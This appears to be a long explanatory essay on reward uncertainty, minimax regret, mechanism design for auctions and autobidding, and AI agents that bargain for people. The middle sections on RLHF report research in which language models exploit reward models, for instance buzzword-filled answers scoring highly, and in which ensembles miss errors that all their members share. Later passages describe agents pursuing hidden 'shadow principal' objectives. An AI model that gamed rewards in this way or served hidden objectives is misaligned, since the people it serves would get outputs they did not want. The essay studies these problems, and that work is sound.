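They also tried judging a whole path by its single least favourable reward, but judging each step by its own least favourable reward was substantially more robust. The robot had only a limited sample of candidate rewards, and judging a whole path works only if one of them penalises every dangerous terrain. Judging each step separately makes the robot more pessimistic, because it may judge a path by a mixture of rewards that matches no single candidate.

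Minimax regret compares each reward with its own best outcome, so it doesn't depend on where each reward's zero is set. It still requires the rewards to be on a common scale. If someone recorded revenue in dollars and profit in cents, the price chosen by minimax regret would rise from 57.5 to 63.6, and the price chosen by averaging the rewards would rise from 57.5 to 64.9.

### Lava and gold

Suppose Alice's robot could save four steps by crossing a patch of lava, each step saved adds 1 to the total reward, and the proxy gives no information about lava. The true reward for crossing could be anything from −100 to 100, with every value equally likely. Crossing would therefore change the total by between −96 and +104 compared with going round.

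Crossing is better than going round by 4 points on average, so a robot that averages will cross. The largest regret is 96 for crossing and 104 for going round, so minimax regret also favours crossing. Only the worst-case rule keeps the robot out of the lava. Averaging would also keep it out if the robot started out believing that unfamiliar terrain is usually bad. With an expected lava reward of −20, crossing would look 16 points worse than going round.

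The worst-case rule would also keep the robot away from something unfamiliar but good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Similarly, a pricing system that had never tested a free cleaning service for owners would never offer one, because it would always be a loss under some candidate reward.

### What an answer is worth

The system could instead ask the designer which reward is right. If the answer is revenue, it charges 50 and scores 2,500. If the answer is profit, it charges 65 and scores 1,225. Its expected score if it asks is therefore 1,862.50, compared with at most 1,806.25 if it doesn't, so the answer is worth 56.25. Asking is worthwhile if the designer's time and any delay cost less than that.

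For a system that would otherwise charge 50 or 65, the answer is worth 112.50, twice as much, because each of those prices scores only 1,750 on average. An answer that is wrong one time in ten is worth 36. If the odds favour revenue by 9.5 to 1, a perfectly reliable answer is worth about 19. These figures are for one pricing decision, and a platform that resets its prices every week could use the same answer each time.

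### Minimax regret over many decisions

Computer scientists studied this problem well before inverse reward design. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, considered a designer who can give only an upper and a lower bound for each reward. Their system looks for the policy that achieves

min over π of max over r of [V*(r) − V(π, r)]

V(π, r) is the total reward that policy π earns if the true reward is r, and V*(r) is the most that any policy could earn. If the largest value of V*(r) − V(π, r) across all possible r is 10, then no other policy could earn over 10 more than π, whatever the true reward is.

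The method finds this policy by alternating between two calculations. The first picks the best policy against a list of objections, each pairing a possible reward function with a rival policy. The second searches for the strongest objection to that policy and adds it to the list.

On the car platform, the process might start at a price of 50. The strongest objection to 50 is that the designer meant profit, in which case the best price would have been 65 and the regret is 225. With only that objection on the list, the best price is 65. The strongest objection to 65 is that the designer meant revenue, in which case the best price would have been 50. With both objections on the list, the best price is 57.5, where the largest regret is 56.25. No other objection to 57.5 gives a larger regret, so the process stops.

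The search for objections is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. A faster approximation kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10 percent. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard and describes methods that save work by considering only policies that are best under at least one possible reward. If the cost could be anything from 0 to 30, these methods would consider only prices from 50 to 65.

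Regan and Boutilier's system then asks questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the bounds. If the designer wants to subtract some cost between 0 and 30, the system asks whether the cost is at least 15. Either answer halves the range of best prices, which cuts the largest regret to a quarter, from 56.25 to 14.06. A second question reduces it to 3.52 and a third to 0.88. If each question cost 5, only the first two would be worth asking by this measure.

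With many unknown rewards, the system must also decide which one to ask about. Regan and Boutilier compared two methods. The first asks about the reward with the widest bounds, and the second gives more weight to rewards that matter to the current policy or its strongest alternative. They tested both on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, one for every combination of 10 states and 5 actions. The second method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50.

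By the end, the method had reduced the total width of the bounds only to 67.8 percent of the original. Asking about the widest bounds reduced the total width to 15.6 percent but lowered regret more slowly. Most of the designer's preferences made no difference to the decision, so the system did not need to learn them. The information-gain method of Mindermann and colleagues, by contrast, treats any uncertainty about the reward as worth removing, even if it does not affect the decision.

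A larger test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12 percent of the 900 rewards. A version that planned for the worst case asked about 68 percent of them. In both tests, a program answered the questions from the true reward without mistakes. A platform with thousands of cars would also have far more than 90 states.

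Later work covers uncertainty about more than rewards. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also allows for uncertainty about what each action will lead to. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses a finite list of possible decision problems, which can differ in their rewards, starting points and effects of actions. This approach would suit a platform when both its designer's wishes and owners' reactions are uncertain.

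### Penalties for uncertainty in training

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Some train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. They can then train the language model to maximize the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

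Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers all of these:

adjusted reward = −k × ln(average of e^(−r/k))

Here r is the score from each reward model, and a smaller k means more caution. The result approaches the mean score as k grows and the lowest score as k approaches zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2k. Hahami and colleagues recommend this bell-curve version for small ensembles, though they note that with five models the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent. Their paper is theoretical and does not test the formula in training.

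The variance penalty can lead to a very bad choice when the scores do not follow a bell curve. On the car platform, the variance at a price of p is (15 × (100 − p))². Subtracting 0.01 times the variance from the average gives a best price of about 86.9. Revenue there is 1,137 and owners' profit is 744, both far below their values at 65. The penalty raises the price because the two rewards give the same score at 100, where nobody rents a car. The full formula cannot lead to such a price, because it always ranks an outcome higher if it scores higher under both rewards.

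Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to give a range for each score and reduce the influence of answers with wide ranges. To show why this is needed, they give an example of four answers to a request for a brief tip. A wordy answer full of buzzwords scores 20 and a good one scores 8. The four scores average 9, so ordinary training discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the wordy one.

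Pan and colleagues measured how well the model predicted rewards on three datasets, using the half of the answers it was most confident about. It explained 54.3, 79.4 and 98.5 percent of the variation in rewards, modestly more than the 52.7, 77.0 and 95.5 percent explained by the best competing model on each dataset. They say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments do not measure that, and they leave broader tests of its effect on training to future work.

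In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trained policies with a system that divides the estimated value of an action by 1 + λ(ασ₁ + βσ₂). Here σ₁ measures disagreement among five value estimates, σ₂ measures disagreement among three simulated annotators, and λ, α and β are fixed weights. On a ten-by-ten grid with traps that offered a false reward, its policies visited traps 274 times over the last 100 episodes, 93.6 percent fewer than the 4,289.5 visits for a standard method.

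In a smaller grid, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, so the system mostly learned to avoid harm. Singha reports that the gap between observed and true return fell to 3.2, but the same table lists an observed return of 9.1 and a true return of −4.0, a gap of 13.1.

The test also favoured the method, because one simulated annotator gave erratic scores specifically to the traps, creating the disagreement that the method relies on there. Without the annotators' disagreement, average trap visits in the smaller grid rose from about zero to four. Singha attributes failures of this kind to "spurious agreement" among the value estimates.

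Dividing by uncertainty also brings back the problem of the zero, because it lowers positive values but raises negative ones. For example, if an uncertain action's value of −10 is divided by 2, the action scores −5 and beats an action known to be worth −6. Singha's proofs about the penalty assume that values are not negative.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

All of these methods rely on reward models disagreeing where they are wrong. Suppose a platform trains ten reward models on booking records that omit owners' costs. At a price of 50, all ten give a score of about 2,500. The variance is close to zero, so there is almost no penalty, although the owners' profit is only 1,000.

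Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking in language models. The ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained from different random seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. Several kinds of hacking persisted because every member made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this pattern, in which combining models removes their independent errors but leaves the errors they share.

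*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that every model shares. If every model overrates an answer by 5 points, the scores are the same as if accurate models had judged an answer that really is 5 points better.

They also calculate how many independent models an ensemble is worth. For J models with errors of equal size and an average correlation of ρ (rho) between them, the number is

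J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The four models may be somewhat more independent than this suggests, because the test measured errors against another model's scores, and that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

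Another of their tests used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model had written the answers, and about 37 percent of the problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the problems, and penalising uncertainty gave one for 10.8 percent, a difference of one problem. Using five models instead of one helped slightly, by about 3 percentage points.

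Finding an error that the models share requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an answer key. Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the models with two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, in order to calculate an upper limit on the remaining error. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. For a pricing platform, the outside evidence would have to include what rentals cost the owners.

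## Asking agents what they want, and when the answers can be trusted

A system that is unsure whether "revenue" should include owners' costs can ask its designer, who has good reason to answer honestly because honesty leads to a better system. The platform could also ask car owners what each rental costs them, but they may have a reason to lie because their answers can change what they receive.

If the platform reimburses owners for whatever cost they report, an owner whose true cost is 30 can report 40 and collect an extra 10 on every rental. The owner does best by telling the truth if the platform instead uses the reported cost only to choose the owner's most profitable price, and the owner keeps the revenue. Reporting 30 then leads to a price of 65 and a profit of 1,225, while reporting 40 leads to a price of 70 and a profit of 1,200.

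Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose such rules. *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (Wilkens, Cavallo and colleagues, 2018) defines a mechanism as a rule that takes agents' reports of their preferences and picks an outcome and a price for each agent. A mechanism is truthful, or incentive compatible, if each agent does at least as well by reporting honestly as by lying, whatever the others report.

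### Why honest bidding is best in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and wants to maximize surplus, which is value minus payment.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid. If a bidder values the item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 6, bidding 10 wins and leaves a surplus of 4. Any other bid above 6 has the same result, and a bid below 6 loses the item. If the highest rival bid is 13, bidding 10 loses and the surplus is zero, but the bidder could win only by paying 13 for something worth 10. No bid does better than 10 in either case, so the bidder does not need to guess what the rivals will do. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so a bid of 10 could never earn a surplus. The bidder has to bid less,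 and how much less depends on the competition.

Suppose two items are sold in separate second-price auctions, and a bidder values each at 10. The highest rival bids are 6 for the first item and 13 for the second.

| Bid on each item | Items won | Total payment | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First only | 6 | 4 |
| 14 | Both | 19 | 1 |

A bidder who maximises surplus bids 10. Another bidder might instead want as many items as possible without paying more in total than they are worth. Two items are worth 20 together and cost 19, so this bidder bids above 13 and wins both. Honest bidding is not best for this bidder in the same auction, because the proof that it is best assumes that bidders maximise surplus.

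This matters to the platform because, if the rivals bid honestly, the second item goes to someone who values it at 10 instead of someone who values it at 13. A platform that treated bids as values would also conclude that the winner values each item at more than 13.

### What advertisers seem to want

Online advertising is the largest test of these ideas. Many advertisers no longer choose individual bids. They give a bidding program a goal and some limits, and the program works out a bid for each auction (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*). Common limits are a budget and a minimum return, which requires the total value of the ads to be at least some multiple of their total cost. In the example above, the bidder who wins both items has a minimum return of 1.

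Google's *About Smart Bidding* recommends that advertisers who want to increase profit get as many conversions, such as purchases, as they can at a fixed budget or a fixed return. This doesn't always maximise profit. For example, an advertiser who is exactly meeting a target of 2 back for every 1 spent would turn down an ad that costs 8 and brings in 10.

Wilkens, Cavallo and Niazadeh (2017) argue in *GSP — The Cinderella of Mechanism Design* that advertisers do behave this way, citing a pattern they saw regularly at Yahoo. An advertiser tries a product with a small budget and measures the return. If the return is good enough, the advertiser raises the budget and hopes to keep the same return. Otherwise it leaves. In their later paper, Wilkens and colleagues add that agencies often earn a commission on what they spend, so they gain from spending as much as the client's limits allow. These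 are plausible reasons to expect such behavior, but they are not measurements of it.

*Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers* (Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2018) uses data from an experiment on Google's advertising exchange that randomised reserve prices, the lowest prices a seller will accept. A significant set of buyers lowered their bids when reserve prices rose, which standard theory does not predict.

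A minimum return can explain this. Suppose the seller in the two-item example sets a reserve price of 8. The first item now costs 8 instead of 6, so the two together cost 21. The bidder who wanted both can no longer afford them and must stop bidding above 13. A bidder who maximises surplus would still bid 10.

Other advertisers may have different limits. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a field experiment at a major publisher in which advertisers appeared to need people to see their ads a minimum number of times. Such an advertiser has a reason to raise its bids if a reserve price makes it lose some auctions. Reserve prices that took this minimum into account increased revenue by nine percentage points more than those that ignored it.

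The target that an advertiser enters is weaker evidence of what it wants. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Perlroth and Mehta, in which an advertiser who cares only about profit may still prefer a program with a target if the platform can change its rules after seeing the bids, for example by raising the reserve price. A target is in effect a proxy reward that the advertiser writes for the bidding program, and it can also be wrong. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google warned advertisers that they might need to adjust their targets "to make sure they reflect your business goals".

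### An auction that suits advertisers who want volume

Wilkens and colleagues distinguish profit maximisers, who maximise surplus, from value maximisers, who want the most valuable outcome within a spending limit and consider price only to choose between equally valuable outcomes. They prove that the generalised second-price auction is truthful for value maximisers with a limit on what they will pay per click.

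Suppose three advertising slots bring 120, 100 and 80 clicks a day. One advertiser values a click at 10, and its three rivals bid 12, 7 and 4 per click. Each winner pays the next bid below its own.

| Advertiser's bid | Slot | Clicks | Price per click | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Top | 120 | 12 | −240 |
| 10 | Second | 100 | 7 | 300 |
| 5 | Third | 80 | 4 | 480 |

A value maximiser that will pay up to 10 per click does best by bidding 10. Bidding higher either leaves it in the same slot or makes it pay more than 10 per click, and bidding lower either leaves it in the same slot or loses it clicks. A profit maximiser would rather bid 5, because the savings from cheaper clicks outweigh the loss from getting fewer of them.

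Wilkens and colleagues also prove that a strict enough minimum return makes a profit maximiser behave like a value maximiser. In their example, a bidder can buy something worth 1 or something worth 10, and insists on a profit at least as large as its spending. It will pay at most 5 for the larger option. Even at that price it makes a profit of 5, compared with 1 if it got the smaller option for free, so it has no reason to bid low to get the smaller option.

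The proof works best when the options differ greatly. It applies to the second and third slots in the table, which bring 100 and 80 clicks, only if the advertiser insists on a profit of at least four times its spending.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies only to advertisers with a separate limit for each auction. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that the generalised second-price auction is generally not truthful for advertisers whose minimum return applies to their total spending. The bidder who wins both items for 19 has such a limit, as do advertisers who set an average cost per sale. The theorem therefore helps explain the auction's popularity, but does not show that advertisers using today's bidding programs will report their targets honestly.

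### When bidders have different objectives

A platform may have both profit maximisers and value maximisers among its bidders. *Utility Maximizer or Value Maximizer* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the platform knew which were which, it could rank everyone by bid, charge value maximisers the next bid down, and charge profit maximisers a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) price. A VCG price charges each winner for the value their presence takes from others.

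In the slot example, if the advertiser in the second slot dropped out, the rival who bid 7 would move up and gain 20 clicks, worth 140 at that bid. The rival who bid 4 would gain 80 clicks, worth 320. The VCG price is therefore 460 for 100 clicks, or 4.60 per click, compared with 7 under the other rule. A value maximiser who claimed to be a profit maximiser would keep the same slot and save 2.40 per click.

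Lv and colleagues remove this temptation by setting one price for each slot, whichever kind of bidder takes it. Even in the worst case, their rule achieves at least half the highest possible total value, measured by what bidders are willing to pay. They also prove that no truthful rule can guarantee more than four fifths. In an example with five bidders, their rule places a value maximiser who would pay 8 per click above a profit maximiser who would pay 9, which lowers the total value by only about 1 percent.

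### Lying to a bidding program

Bidding programs add another complication because they respond to each other. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) models advertisers who report their limits to programs, which then adjust their bids until none can win more within its limits. The paper proves that neither first-price nor second-price auctions always make honest reporting an advertiser's best choice.

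In their example, advertisers A and B compete for ads on four searches in second-price auctions. A has a budget of 20, and B has a budget of 49. Each program bids the same fraction of its advertiser's value on every search.

| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 2.10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to B | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |
| Bids if A reports 20 (A, B) | 1.47, 0.91 | 28, 18.20 | 21, 22.75 | 14, 91 |
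| Bids if A reports 10 (A, B) | 2.10, 0.22 | 40, 4.35 | 30, 5.43 | 20, 21.74 |

If A reports its budget honestly, it wins the first two searches and pays 19.11. If it claims to have only 10, it wins the first three and pays 10. After the false report, A's program bids A's full values, so B pays 20 for the fourth search. Winning the third as well would cost B another 30, bringing its spending to 50, just over its budget. B's program therefore bids low, which reduces what A pays.

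But the bids in the last row would also be stable if A had honestly reported 20, because A still could not afford the fourth search and B could not afford the third. An honest report can therefore lead to either outcome, but Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that the false report always wins A the first three searches. A gains from the lie because it rules out the worse outcome.

Alimohammadi and colleagues count an auction as truthful only if the worst result of an honest report is at least as good as the best result of any lie. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, consider this too strict. They imagine a cautious advertiser, who compares the worst result of each report, and an optimistic one, who compares the best. Second-price auctions are truthful for both when advertisers report a target cost per sale, but if bidding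 programs must bid a fixed fraction of value, the proof covers only auctions with two advertisers.

The result does not extend to budgets, as the example above shows. A cautious advertiser would report 10, because that guarantees three searches, while an honest report might win only two.

The type of auction also matters. In a second-price auction, one advertiser's bids set another's costs, so a change to one target can cause every other program to adjust. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, show that an advertiser can win more by demanding a higher return. First-price auctions largely avoid this problem, which Li and Tang suggest may be one reason Google moved some of its AdSense auctions to first-price bidding in 2021.

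Alimohammadi and colleagues similarly find that first-price auctions are truthful if every program bids a fixed fraction of value. But bidding a fixed fraction is not the best strategy in a first-price auction, so an advertiser might gain by splitting its campaign into several with different limits. They also find that advertisers have less reason to lie when competing closely for the same searches.

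These results show that agents can gain by lying, but not how often or how much. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) cites a 2019 evaluation with real-world data, which found that advertisers had very little to gain by misstating their values and budgets. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) presents a bidding program that limits what an advertiser can gain by misreporting its values. The limit on the total gain over T auctions grows in proportion to √T. With 100 times as many auctions, the total limit is 10 times as large, so the limit per auction falls to a tenth.

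*Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (Liu, Shen and Wang, 2026) presents a rule under which advertisers do best by reporting their true budgets and minimum returns. The platform calculates prices at which total demand for ads equals supply. It earns at least half the revenue it could if it already knew every advertiser's limits.

However, Liu and colleagues assume that the platform knows what each ad is worth to each advertiser. A platform may be able to predict how likely a click is to produce a sale, but the sale's value depends on the advertiser's margins and plans. If the platform gets those values wrong, honest reports of budgets and returns will not correct them.

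### Learning what a person wants while helping

A system has less reason to expect lies from a person if it wants what that person wants. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues describe a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot learns about the function from the person's actions while trying to help, and the person can choose actions that teach the robot.

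In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes many more. Suppose a paperclip is worth 49 cents to the person and a staple 51 cents. Two staples are worth $1.02 and one of each is worth $1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples.

The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. If the person makes two staples, the robot would probably conclude that the person much prefers staples and make 90, worth $45.90. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth $50. The person gives up 2 cents to gain $4.10. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, so it doesn't account for this kind of teaching.

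The method depends on the asker and the agent sharing a reward. A platform that earns more when advertisers pay more does not share its advertisers' objective. A bidding program that works for one advertiser comes closer, but advertiser A still gained by lying to its own program because of how advertiser B's program responded. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) describes the same problem for programs that learn to bid. In second-price auctions, users can gain by misreporting their values to their own programs, but in first-price auctions they prefer to tell the truth.

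The problem is harder when one system serves several people. Suppose a robot gives an item to whoever reports the highest value for it. If one person values it at 10 and another at 8, the second can report 100 and get it. A second-price auction would discourage this by making that person pay 10. Rules without payments are much more limited. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if such a rule involves no chance and can produce three or more outcomes, and people can rank those outcomes in any order, then either one person always gets their way or someone can sometimes gain by lying.

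Arnaud Fickinger, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others studied a partial way round this in 2020. In their model, people first do some work for themselves, and the robot learns what they want from how they do it. Anyone who misleads the robot therefore earns less from their own work. Suppose growing the wrong crop on their own plot would lower someone's reward by 5 but persuade the robot to plant a shared field in a way that raised it by 3. They would do better to grow the crop they want. If the shared field were ten times as large and the gain were 30, they would have a reason to mislead the robot. Fickinger and colleagues prove that honest behaviour is best when people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own work. That condition is least likely to hold when the robot does most of the work.

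### Assuming less about agents

Robust mechanism design is the study of rules that work even if the designer knows little about the agents. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson urged theorists to rely less on facts that real designers and bidders don't know, such as the exact probabilities of everyone's values.

Reserve prices show what this caution can cost. Suppose two bidders maximise surplus, and their values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A second-price auction without a reserve price earns 33.3 on average. The best reserve price, 50, raises that to 41.7, so a seller who leaves it out gives up a fifth of the best average revenue. But if values range from 0 to 40, a reserve price of 50 earns nothing, while an auction without one earns 13.3 on average.

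Gabriel Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) makes a similar point about pay. Suppose an employer knows that a worker can produce output worth 100 with effort that costs the worker 36. If that were the worker's only option, the employer could pay 36 and keep 64. But if the worker can also do nothing and still collect the wage, the employer may get no output.

Paying the worker 60 percent of the output is safer. The known option would leave the worker with 24 after effort, so the worker will choose another option only if it is worth at least as much to them. Any such option must produce at least 40, of which the employer keeps at least 16. Carroll proves that sharing output in this way gives the employer the best possible guarantee. But if the worker chooses the known option, the employer keeps 40 instead of 64.

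These rules assume less about what agents believe or can do, but they still assume that agents maximise either surplus or pay minus effort. A second-price auction without a reserve price needs no information about bidders' beliefs, but a bidder who wants volume rather than surplus will not bid honestly.

*Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assumes less about objectives. Bidders maximise surplus, but each also has a private minimum return. A bidder who values the item at 10 and wants at least twice its payment back can pay no more than 5. Zhuang and colleagues design truthful auctions based on this maximum payment. If no bidder demands more than twice its payment back, the auctions can guarantee close to half the revenue of the best truthful auction. Bidders do best by reporting honestly whatever the probabilities of different values, but the seller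 must know those probabilities for the revenue guarantee to hold.

The auction sells a single item, so it avoids the problem of a limit that covers many purchases. *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers* (2026) leaves open which auction is best for buyers with budgets or minimum returns.

A seller can also post fixed prices without asking about objectives. If the two items cost 6 and 13, the bidder who maximises surplus buys the first and the bidder who wants volume buys both. Neither gains by pretending to be the other, as long as the seller does not use their purchases to set later prices. But the seller then has to find good prices without learning from an auction what rivals would pay.

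## AI agents that buy and bargain for people

People who ask a language model to buy or bargain for them give it a goal in words, whereas an advertiser gives a bidding program a number, such as a budget or a target return. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to bargain with suppliers at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

### An instruction is an incomplete contract

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for "the cheapest flight" from Melbourne to Washington, and it buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) uses this example to show how an agent with no preferences of its own can still go wrong. The instruction didn't mention refunds or layovers, just as the contract for peas didn't mention hurricanes.

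The model fills such gaps from its training and from whatever else it can read, such as the developer's hidden instructions or the user's emails. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals", because an agent may reflect their objectives as well as the user's.

A language model has no use for a share of the savings, so the user has to rely on the wording of the instruction and on the model's training to fill any gaps well. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, call the resulting risk "specification hazard". The instruction is incomplete and a hidden objective fills the gaps, so the agent may pursue something the user doesn't want. When economists study delegation, they usually worry about moral hazard, in which a worker knows what the employer wants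 but slacks off when nobody is watching. With specification hazard, an agent can work hard at the wrong thing. For example, an agent told to get the best deal possible might aim for a quick and friendly agreement instead.

### One used car, hundreds of instructions

Imas and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by having people write them for the sale of a used car, a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade it in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between left both better off and divided a $4,000 gain between them. Without a deal, neither gained anything.

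Each participant wrote one strategy for an agent buying the car and another for an agent selling it. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run practice negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus was their average gain in the two roles, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents bought at $19,000 and sold at $20,000 would have gained $3,000 and $2,000, for a bonus of $2.50. Other people bargained over the same car themselves, in real time.

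Everyone had the same goal and the same facts, so differences in taste should not have affected the results. eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers, summarizes the study in *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. The summary reports that 299 participants used agents and 304 did not, and that all the agents ran on one model. About 35 percent of the deals between people split the $4,000 equally, compared with about 14 percent of those between agents. The variance of the outcomes was 16.5 percent higher with agents, so a typical result was about 8 percent further from the average. The increase is small, but many people would have expected a shared model to make the outcomes more alike.

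According to Bronevetsky's notes on a talk Imas gave about the study (*Agentic Interactions*, 2026), who wrote the instructions accounted for 73 percent of the variation in outcomes. Measured traits, such as demographics and negotiating experience, accounted for 17 percent, and a numerical summary of the instructions' text accounted for 63 percent. These figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. Subtracting 17 from 73 leaves 56 percentage points that depended on who wrote the instructions but not on any measured trait. Imas and colleagues suggest that people differ in "machine fluency", the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's own objective.

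The 73 percent is weaker evidence for a lasting skill than it seems. Each person wrote only one set of instructions per role, so the calculation cannot separate the writer's skill from the quality of that one text. The same person might have written much better instructions the next day. The 17 percent is more convincing because it comes from traits that the researchers measured separately, including gender. eLLMo reports that women got worse results than men when selling in person, but women's selling agents did better than men's, although the agents had no information about who wrote their instructions.

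People may also misstate their wishes to an agent on purpose. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can gain by bargaining through someone less desperate for a deal, and that an AI agent's preferences are easier to choose than a human negotiator's. A buyer could tell an agent to walk away at any price above $19,000, hoping to force the price down. If the seller tells another agent to refuse anything below $21,000, there will be no sale and both will lose their share of the $4,000. Hadfield and Koh call this theoretical possibility a "race to the bottom".

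### A trial with real belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 employees in its San Francisco office (*Project Deal*, 2026). Its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each person's agent had $100 to spend and bargained without further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One man received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. His agent had apparently judged his taste correctly, but nobody had told it that he didn't need a second one.

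Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals were not carried out. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12.

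The employees did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, their average rating was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that chance could explain. A user who can't tell that an agent has done badly has little reason to correct its instructions.

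Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its results. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in the interview. Instructions mattered a great deal in the car experiment, but those contained a whole strategy, including what to offer first and when to give way, whereas Anthropic compared only one aspect of style. A modest effect could also easily go undetected in a small office market. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with more than 120,000 negotiations between agents given instructions by competition entrants, and found that an agent's warmth and dominance did affect its results.

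The studies also seem to disagree about how much the model matters. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference to the car negotiations, possibly because a better model gives no advantage when the other side has it too. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a simulation in which agents haggled over real consumer products, found that stronger agents got better deals than weaker ones. Sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*.

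### Stating preferences or showing them

If people struggle to describe what they want, an agent could use their past choices instead. Ellis and Huang compared the two approaches with 267 people in the United States. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. Later they chose from 13 new pairs themselves. The researchers gave one Claude Opus 4.5 agent the person's earlier choices and another the written instructions. They then counted how many of the new choices each agent predicted. Some of the participants' pay depended on the agents' choices, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

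| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two earlier choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The difference between 71 and 74 percent is less than half a question per person. But an agent that knew nothing about the person already got 65 percent right, so the instructions added 6 points and the choices added 9. Two earlier choices from the harder pairs were enough to match the written instructions. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75 percent correctly, so the language model probably missed little that could be learned from the choices.

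Claude's written instructions did nearly as well as the choices, which shows that words can convey the information. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People tended to write about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value".

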